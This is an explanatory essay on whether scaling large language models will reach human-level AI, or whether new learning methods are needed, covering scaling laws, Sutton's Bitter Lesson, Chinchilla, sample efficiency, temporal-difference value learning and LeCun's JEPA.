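# Scaling or Understanding: The Debate over How to Reach Human-Level AI, and over Openness and Humility in AI Research

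## What scaling, understanding and human-level cognition mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how to build a machine with the general mental abilities of a person. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict the next piece of text and then train further for conversation and practical tasks. LLMs have improved greatly as companies made them larger and trained them on more data. Researchers give three main answers to the question of whether still larger models and more data will produce human-level AI.

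The scaling hypothesis is the view that existing methods, with ordinary engineering refinements, are enough to reach human-level AI. Scaling means improving a system mainly by increasing data, model size or compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run it) while keeping the basic method. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, attributed progress mainly to increasing resources in his 2024 slides *Human Level AI by 2030?*, with "scaling up" replacing complex algorithms.

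Other researchers think LLMs lack abilities that making them larger won't provide, such as learning from little practice or continuing to learn after release. They would mostly keep neural networks but change how the networks learn. The AI publication Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, in its survey of the alternatives, *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is in between. He thinks existing techniques might get there with some innovation, and puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%.

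The remaining answer is that researchers need a better account of how minds work before they can build a mind. Language technology began with a similar expectation. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, recounts how early machine translation tried to reproduce the levels at which linguists analyse a sentence, from word forms through grammar to meaning, and how statistical systems that counted word sequences later outperformed this approach. "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves," one team leader reportedly remarked in the 1980s. This history suggests that building a machine that talks does not require a theory of language, but it leaves open whether human-level reasoning and learning can also be built without a theory of how they work.

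*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), contrasts "scaling maximalists" with a single broad camp of "paradigm shift advocates", who expect deep learning to need substantial additions. Members of this camp can disagree about whether understanding cognition must come first, because a laboratory could find a new learning method by trial and error, without a theory of the mind.

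The debate is also about how researchers should behave. Openness means two separate things, being willing to pursue rival approaches and disclosing methods and failures. Humility means holding and stating beliefs with no more confidence than the evidence supports.

### How developers make a current model

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how strongly each unit affects the next, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. The network acquires its weights in stages, rather than having programmers write them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes these stages in order.

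Pretraining comes first and uses a vast body of text, often with images and audio. At each point in a text the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that the piece which actually came next gets a higher probability. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers track progress with a number called the loss. For a text of N pieces x₁ to x_N it is the average

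L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

so a model that gave high probability to what came next has a low loss. Perplexity expresses the same thing as e^L (with natural logarithms). A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

A network that has only been pretrained continues text, which doesn't necessarily help the user. According to Popescu-Belis, GPT-3 had not learned that an answer should follow a question, and might rephrase an instruction instead of carrying it out. Around 2022, OpenAI addressed this by building a second model to predict how people would rate a response, then using those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. In a newer kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a piece of code or a mathematical problem, a program checks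 the result, and the training makes the steps that led to a correct answer more likely. Transformer credits this method with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

Models can also use more compute while answering. A "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it replies, and each step takes more computation. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that replied immediately said it was a sugar cube. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

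"Scaling" can therefore mean a bigger network, more text, more practice with rewards or more time to work on each answer, and one can increase without the others. Kaplan (2026) gives figures that show this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A Japanese summary of the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists the numbers for several OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them, with a loss of about 0.876, but scores only 137. Across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly equal losses, the score rose from 130 to 140.

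Most of the difference between o3 and GPT-4o, then, did not come from better text prediction. Developers put a lot of compute into reinforcement learning, so people who regard it as an ordinary refinement can count the difference as a success for scaling, while those who regard it as a different way of learning can take it as a sign that prediction needed a supplement. Part of the disagreement between supporters of the scaling hypothesis and people calling for new methods is about how to classify reinforcement learning, which no benchmark will settle.

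### Two meanings of "understanding"

When researchers say that AI needs understanding, they may mean their own understanding of cognition or the machine's understanding of its subject. Researchers understand cognition if they can explain how minds learn, reason and use language. A machine understands a subject if it has grasped how the parts of that subject relate to each other, rather than just reproducing surface features of what people have written about it.

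Popescu-Belis notes that people who can build a clock know how to measure time, and people who can build a mechanical calculator know how arithmetic works, but people who can build a chatbot do not necessarily know how language works. In Popescu-Belis's view, language technology has not substantially deepened knowledge of how human minds process language, although the models may well understand language "in their own ways". A mechanical calculator is the opposite case, because its builder understands arithmetic but the machine does not. The 1970s medical programs that Transformer describes were like the calculator. AI researchers asked doctors how they recognised bacterial infections and turned the replies into hundreds of if-then rules. The understanding belonged to the doctors, and the programs lacked whatever the doctors could not put into words.

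Understanding in a machine is harder to define. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) ties it to compression. In addition, for example, a system that memorises the sum of every pair of numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and for numbers below 1,000 it needs a million. A system that has found the rule for carrying digits needs the same short procedure in both cases. Memorisation is the limiting case in which the model's description grows with the amount of data instead of with the complexity of the pattern. Understanding also requires the regularity to hold beyond the training sample, because a short rule may capture an accident of that sample.

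*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three levels of understanding that researchers can look for inside a network. At the conceptual level, a model links the diverse appearances of one thing or property. At the next level, it connects facts and keeps track of how the world changes. At the level of principle, a compact mechanism replaces a store of memorised facts. A 2022 experiment that Transformer recounts illustrates the second level. Researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. But a later experiment showed that a model can answer well with a poor grasp of the subject. Models that gave near-perfect driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible routes.

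Some critics argue that a system trained only to predict words can only have memorised patterns. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) rejects that inference as a misconception about optimisation, while accepting that the models differ from people. The Othello result supports the rejection, at least for the small, well-defined world of a board game, because a model trained to predict moves formed an internal representation of the board.

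A model that understood algebra very well would not show that anyone knows how algebraic thinking works, but it would make it harder to argue that people must know this before they can build such a model.

### Two definitions of human-level AI

"Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) also mean different things to different people. Sarma and colleagues define AGI primarily as systems that can do most economically valuable work, in many fields, at least as well as people can. This definition is based on results and is close to the one in OpenAI's charter. They acknowledge that it is vague about which tasks qualify and how many make up "most".

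*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, draws on psychology to list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give private tasks for each faculty to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would then work out what share of those adults the system beats on each faculty, producing a profile with ten entries. A system that lags behind people on even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence.

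A hypothetical system writes software, keeps accounts, drafts contracts and deals with customers as well as competent staff do, and could take over most of an economy's paid work equally well. Its weights stay fixed after training. It can follow a new procedure when given instructions, but the firm has to supply them again the next day, and a month of practice leaves it no better at the job unless it is trained again. The system meets RAND's definition because it can do the work, but it fails the cognitive profile on learning. Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in front of them, and they want systems to acquire *and retain* new skills over time.

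A defender of the system might give it a notebook. Burnell and colleagues would allow this, since they favour testing a whole system with its built-in tools. A good enough notebook might help the system remember facts better than the median person, but it is less clear whether notes can replace skill that comes with practice.

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how it is defined. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median expected date differed by 69 years depending on whether researchers were asked about the full automation of labour or about machines able to do most human professions. Two people can also agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived, because they define it differently.

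### Why "brute force" is a contested label

People often describe scaling as brute force, including some who don't oppose it. Transformer, for example, uses the phrase while granting that the method works. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay on the long-run advantage of general methods that exploit computation, describes an earlier use of the phrase in computer chess. After a program built on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers who had tried to build human chess knowledge into their programs said that "brute force" had won this time, but that it was not a general strategy or how people played.

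For search the description is fair enough. A chess position offers something like 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means nearly 3 quadrillion lines of play. A program can skip many of them, but its strength still comes from examining a huge number of possibilities. Sutton treats learning as a separate way of using computation, and training a network does work differently. Consider a network with a billion weights, and suppose that each could take only two values. The number of possible settings would have about 300 million digits, and no computer could try them all. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does not attempt it. It measures the error on some examples, calculates for each weight w which direction would reduce that error, and takes a small step that way:

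w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. *The New Associationism* (2026) contrasts this with classical search over explicit rules, in which the program scores whole hypotheses. Here the correction comes from individual examples.

The product of training also differs from a list. If a network has found regularities that are shorter to state than the data, it has done the opposite of enumeration. It is not settled why training so often finds such regularities. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports the suggestion that deep networks have a built-in bias towards simple functions that generalise well, and describes a theory that is still being developed.

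"Brute force" may refer only to the amount of compute used, and that claim has more support. Sarma and colleagues report that the compute behind leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Yet Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate how much the company uses. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations per training run, including models that advanced the frontier. That is still a huge amount of computation, but it does not suggest that each advance came simply from the largest run anyone could afford.

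Learning and search can also work together, which makes the label awkward to apply. In July 2026 an AI model produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra about when polynomial maps can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* nevertheless describes the achievement as search, because the hard part seems to have been finding a good route through an enormous space of possible maps.

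## The case that scaling is enough

The best-known argument for scaling comes from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computation have beaten the alternatives "by a large margin". He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Researchers mostly work as if the amount of computation available to them were constant, in which case the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the problem. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and programs that can use it overtake programs that can't.

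Sutton gives four cases. In chess, massive search beat Kasparov in 1997. Go followed about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search, and all of it proved irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched on a large scale and learned from playing against themselves how promising a position was. In the 1970s DARPA, the American military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants wrote in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. The statistical programs needed much more computation, and they won. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but modern networks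 learn from the images what to look for.

In each case, as Sutton sees it, researchers build in knowledge, which helps at first and pleases them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Sutton writes that these two general methods "seem to scale arbitrarily" with computation, and argues that researchers should stop building in their own ideas of space, objects or other agents and build in only methods that can discover such things.

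Sutton's essay does not mention language models, though it came out a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early LLM. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called LLMs a way of using massive computation but also of "putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expected systems that learn from experience to replace them. Anyone who cites the essay in favour of LLMs therefore also has to argue that predicting text is one of the general methods Sutton had in mind.

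### Did computation win on its own?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that the winning systems were full of human design. The networks that transformed image recognition use convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture to detect the same pattern everywhere. People chose this design because an object can appear anywhere in the frame, and it leaves the network with much less to learn. A three-by-three grid has nine weights. A layer linking every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every point of an equally large output would have about 2.5 billion weights, and would have to learn to recognize a cat in the left corner separately from a cat in the right corner.

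Brooks also thinks that learning systems still rely on some human knowledge, only less visibly. One network for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different lighting. A developer could teach the network the same thing by collecting and labelling enormous numbers of pictures, but Brooks thinks this also builds in human knowledge, and that calling it pure learning is "sleight of hand". The better lesson, he argues, is to count a system's total cost, including electricity and the labour of designing the network and preparing the data. He put the power use of a self-driving car's computers at about 2,500 watts and that of the human brain at 20.

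Sutton had already granted that vision networks keep convolution and a few similar assumptions. The historical claim is about a trend towards building in less, and later experiments tested whether that trend would extend to convolution. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the kind of network behind LLMs, and gave it pictures cut into small squares. After training on 1.3 million images, the transformer was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million to 300 million images, it caught up and then did better. Given enough data, the network could learn what the designers of convolution had built in by hand.

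This only partly supports Sutton. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that convolutional networks did about as well as vision transformers when given comparable compute and data. The assumption built into convolutional networks had become unnecessary, but it had not limited their performance, so the result does not support Sutton's stronger claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds systems back.

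Recent estimates also support Brooks's point about ingenuity. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Most of the algorithmic gain comes from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Supporters of scaling can answer that these changes make learning more efficient in general and don't teach a machine anything about chess or grammar, so they count as the ordinary refinements that the scaling hypothesis allows. That is a fair answer to Brooks, but it means that scaling, as its supporters use the word, includes a steady supply of human invention, which cheaper chips alone would not guarantee.

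The historical cases also all had a clear measure of success. A game has a winner, a recording has a correct transcript and a photograph of a cat has a correct label, so researchers could always check whether a program had improved. Many human abilities have no such clear measure, and we can't tell from Sutton's history whether relying on computation will work best for those too.

### Scaling laws

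Sutton's essay doesn't quantify how much a given amount of computation improves performance. Researchers try to measure this with scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or compute. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss of each. The loss followed a power law, falling in a straight line when plotted against model size, data or compute on logarithmic axes. Some of the lines stayed straight over a more than ten-million-fold increase in one of these quantities. Within wide limits, it made little difference whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

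For a developer who divides compute well between model size and training, their formula is roughly

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant that comes from the fit. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, so it cuts the loss by about 11%. To halve the loss, a developer needs to multiply compute by a number k for which k^0.05 = 2. That makes k equal to 2^20, which is about a million.

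Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted a formula that separates the effects of model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor can't always pick which of several sensible words a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

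The new formula changed the advice on how to use more compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and trained it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and almost five times as much text.

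| Model | Weights (N) | Pieces of text (D) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.084 | 0.163 | 1.937 |

An infinitely large network trained only on Gopher's text would still have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scaling "laws" are summaries of experiments, and researchers revise them. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Chinchilla data and found that the published constants did not fit it well, but that the same form of equation with different constants did.

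The floor E also changes how much compute progress seems to require. If a loss of 1.69 is unavoidable, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.94, because compute can reduce only the part above the floor. Training compute, C, is roughly proportional to N times D. If a developer chooses the best balance of N and D, the avoidable loss shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), which is about C^−0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the avoidable loss. Halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute, which is still a steep increase but far less than a million times.

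Supporters of scaling find these results encouraging mainly because they follow a regular pattern. A company can train small models, extend the trend and estimate what a very expensive model will achieve before paying for it. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Steep compute requirements also matter less if the supply of compute keeps growing, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that cheaper hardware, more spending and better algorithms together increase effective compute about tenfold a year.

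### From lower loss to new abilities

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, a difference of 8%. OpenAI reported that GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, a clear fail, while GPT-4 scored 298, a comfortable pass. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures are on a different scale from Hoffmann's. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss depends on the data and on how a developer cuts text into pieces, so it's safest to compare models from one family.

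*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares language models' average benchmark scores with how well they compress text, which is another way of measuring prediction, and finds a nearly linear relationship. Predicting specific abilities in advance is harder. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A forecaster in 2020 could have extended the curve to the correct loss without knowing that a model at that level would produce new mathematics.

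Part of the difficulty is that steady improvement at each step of a problem looks like a sudden new ability when a test counts only final answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. Genewein and colleagues accept that some apparent jumps come from the choice of measure in this way, but they leave open whether larger models also make real ones.

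Training after pretraining further weakens the link between loss and capability, since GPT-4o and o3 had equal losses but very different scores. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without getting better at predicting text. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, the pretraining laws cover only about half of the progress that people attribute to scaling.

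### Why predicting text might require understanding the world

Lower loss matters more if it brings understanding, and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a reason in 2023 interviews to expect that it does. People write to describe events, solve problems and pursue aims. A model can predict some of their text from spelling and common phrases, but to predict the rest well, Sutskever argued, it has to capture whatever caused people to write those words.

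Sutskever's example was a detective novel. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and says "the murderer is", and the next word is a name. To give the right name a high probability, a reader must have followed the clues and the motives. Word frequencies won't be enough, since a good author makes sure the murderer isn't the obvious suspect.

We can calculate how much this reasoning lowers a model's training loss. Ryan Greene's *Compression and Intelligence* (2026) explains how prediction relates to compression. If a model gives probability p to the next word, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that word, and the training loss is the average number of bits per piece of text. Recording the murderer's name takes 3.3 bits if the model considers ten suspects equally likely, but only 0.15 bits if it has solved the mystery and is 90% sure. A novel might have 100,000 pieces of text,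 so solving the crime lowers the average by only about 0.00003 bits.

Training a model to predict text rewards reasoning, but much less than it rewards learning to spell or learning which names occur in the book. Once a model has learned the common patterns, mostly rare and difficult ones remain, and supporters of scaling expect understanding to develop as it learns these. This would explain why a major new ability can lower the loss only slightly. It may also explain why reinforcement learning adds so much. If a developer rewards a model only for naming the right murderer, the whole reward depends on reasoning that barely affected the loss in pretraining.

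Sutskever's argument is strongest for a perfect predictor. Real models are imperfect and can lower their loss with a mixture of real understanding and shortcuts that work on most text. Researchers have found examples of both, understanding in the Othello network, which formed a representation of the board, and shortcuts in the New York models, which gave good directions from a badly wrong map. Shortcuts become harder to sustain as loss falls, but a developer can't tell from the loss which ones remain.

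Genewein and colleagues offer a more theoretical reason to take prediction seriously. They start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer program could express, giving simpler explanations more weight and adjusting the weights as new observations arrive. It then uses the resulting predictions to plan the actions that should bring the most reward. No agent does better on average across all the environments that a program could describe, with simpler environments counting for more.

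No computer can run AIXI, since it would have to consider infinitely many programs and can't tell which of them will finish. But the report treats training a large network to predict a vast body of text as an approximation of AIXI with limited resources, one that should improve with scale. Developers would then add planning, much as they now give models more time to reason. This makes the combination of pretraining and later training look less arbitrary. The argument doesn't show how much compute a good enough approximation would take, and the straightforward ways of approximating AIXI need explosively growing compute for steady gains. Genewein and colleagues call the theoretical arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

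### Learning and planning as search

*From AGI to ASI* also makes a more direct argument from compute to intelligence, building on Sutton. Learning is a search through possible models of the world for one that fits, and planning is a search through possible futures for a good one. If search is central to intelligence, more compute means more intelligence because it allows more search.

Genewein and colleagues identify a weak point in this case, which is that giving more compute to naive search fails almost everywhere outside toy problems, including in chess. A chess program that examined every continuation would need about 35 times the compute to look one move further ahead, so ten times the compute would not add even one move. Programs became strong because their designers found ways to search less. The standard method skips lines that a sensible opponent would never allow. At its best,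 it reduces the effective number of choices per move to the square root of 35, or about six, so ten times the compute is enough to look one move further. A program that can judge a position without playing the game to its end saves far more compute.

How much intelligence a system gains from more compute depends on how efficiently it searches, and developers need a way to supply that efficiency. Go is the best example supporters of scaling have of supplying it through compute. The strongest programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves, without anyone writing down what a good position looks like. Developers could therefore use more computation to improve the programs' judgement, which made further search more productive. An LLM might work in a similar way. Pretraining gives it a sense of which steps are promising, reasoning time lets it explore them, and reinforcement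 learning teaches it from the attempts that succeed.

The comparison has a limit, because a game of Go ends with a definite result that is easy to check, so a program can play millions of games and get a clear result from each. Answers in mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, which may be why reinforcement learning has worked so well there. It is harder to scale up the search for a good business strategy or a sound political judgement when it takes years to find out whether an answer was right.

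### What researchers at the laboratories say in 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the clearest recent defence of prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that most of modern AI's seemingly specialised techniques are ways of "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. Improvements in that process are therefore the key to understanding progress in AI. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities once the loss on OpenAI's test data reaches about 0.68 to 0.70.

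Pachocki does not expect this to come from larger budgets alone. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Ben Lorica (2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Supporters of scaling can therefore admit that human-level AI needs methods nobody has yet invented, and still expect today's approach to lead there if scaled-up models help to invent them.

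OpenAI's history suggests that prediction was not always the main source of progress. Mowshowitz points out that, except in the larger GPT-4.5, the company's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement in that period came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that this pattern may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test data.

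Kaplan, at Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which has become a large operation. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article. Genewein and colleagues observe that the stages after general pretraining have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. Supporters of scaling therefore defend a broader position in 2026 than they did in 2020, when they mostly used "scaling" to mean bigger models and more text.

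Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that even this broader recipe, as it stands, will not reach human-level AI, which they define as a system that matches a median person on most cognitive tasks. It lacks, among other things, much longer memory, better decision-making in changing situations and the ability to keep acquiring skills after release (continual learning). They classify work on these problems as evolution of the current approach and reserve "paradigm shift" for completely new architectures or training procedures. By that classification, a person can believe in scaling and still think that today's models lack something essential, as long as ordinary research can add it without replacing the underlying method.

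## The case that scaling needs new learning methods

Some researchers accept that human-level AI will take large networks and a lot of compute, but think current training methods lack something that scaling won't supply. One of them is Ilya Sutskever, who made the detective-novel argument for prediction while at OpenAI and has since co-founded Safe Superintelligence to try a different approach. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with Patel.

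Sutskever calls the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because its predictable returns made it a low-risk investment. He thinks another hundredfold increase would make models different but would not transform everything, and that the field now lacks ideas more than computers. AlexNet, the 2012 network that changed image recognition, trained on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had shown it working at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Trying a new idea may therefore take little compute, but convincing others that it should become the standard has taken much more.

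### Learning from little practice

Sutskever's complaint is partly about sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a learner needs to acquire a skill. He imagines one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. Developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate variations. He suspects they also choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the tests used to judge the model. This could explain why a late-2025 model could pass hard programming tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second bug, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

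Transformer illustrates the gap with driving. Its reporter needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles on real roads, and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the reporter would have covered 1,500 miles, so the robotaxis have driven more than 130,000 times that distance on real roads alone.

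That ratio overstates the difference. It counts all 200 million miles the cars have driven, though they could have learned from fewer, and it leaves out the learner's earlier experience. A 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours and has spent them learning to see, move and guess what other people will do next. Waymo's real-world miles come to about 6.7 million hours at the same speed. If we count all the learner's waking hours and leave out Waymo's simulated miles, the ratio falls from 130,000 to about 70.

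Evolution may explain much of what remains. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though a small child spends most of the time at home and sees little variety. Driving is therefore weak evidence that people learn better than machines. Mathematics and programming are stronger evidence, because they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them quickly and reliably. Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better learning method, not just better starting knowledge.

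Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist whom Transformer interviewed, is less sure. People might be better only at "learning the things that are relevant in the human world" and have no advantage at predicting how a protein folds. Programming could also draw on older abilities such as language and planning, in which case its recent invention is weaker evidence than Sutskever thinks.

But the size of the human genome limits what evolution can have supplied. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like a finished network of that size. It could contain a compact learning procedure and a sense of what is worth attention, which is what people who want new methods are looking for. The evolutionary reply explains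 where the human method may have come from, but it doesn't show that today's training is as good.

### Feedback before the end

Sutskever suggests that a value function, an estimate of how well things are going, helps teenagers learn so quickly. A teenager learning to drive knows at once that a turn went badly. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer. A grader scores the answer, and every step gets credit or blame from that one score. If the model went wrong at step 100, it gets no signal about the mistake until it has finished.

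Temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described mathematically in the 1980s, is a way to learn such an estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the value of the present situation, and V(s′) is the value of the next one. r is any reward received in between, γ sets how much later rewards count, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose a chess program rates its chances at 0.6, loses a piece and now rates them at 0.3. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, it lowers its estimate for the earlier position to 0.57 without waiting for the game to end. According to Transformer, the brain's dopamine system uses the same algorithm.

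In people, emotions may be part of the value function. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose a pair of socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thinks evolution may have built in this emotional part.

Sutskever expects value functions to make reinforcement learning faster, but he doesn't think they are the missing idea, because a model could learn the same things more slowly without them. The deeper problem is why people generalise so well. He told Patel that he had opinions about the principle involved but couldn't discuss them freely, so other researchers can't test them. He also acknowledged that human neurons may do more computation than researchers assume. If so, part of the human advantage comes from compute, which would strengthen the case for scaling.

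### Predicting states instead of pixels

Yann LeCun has a different explanation, that models learn to predict the wrong things. To act sensibly, a system needs a world model, an internal representation that lets it predict how a situation will change, including after its own actions. A network trained on text can form a partial one, as the Othello experiment showed. LeCun doubts that text is enough, and he thinks predicting video pixel by pixel wastes effort. Even a small colour video frame, 224 by 224 pixels, contains about 150,000 numbers. Many of them record details such as the flicker of leaves, which nobody can predict and a driver can ignore.

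His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose the system is watching a car approach a junction. A network called the encoder turns the frames so far into a shorter list of numbers, an abstract description of the scene. A copy of the encoder does the same for the frames that come next. A third network, the predictor, tries to work out the second description from the first, and training reduces the distance between its prediction and the real one:

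L = ‖P(E(x)) − E′(y)‖.

Here x is the observed input, y is what the system must predict, E is the encoder, E′ is its copy and P is the predictor. The error is not computed from pixels, so the encoder can discard details about the leaves and keep the car's position.

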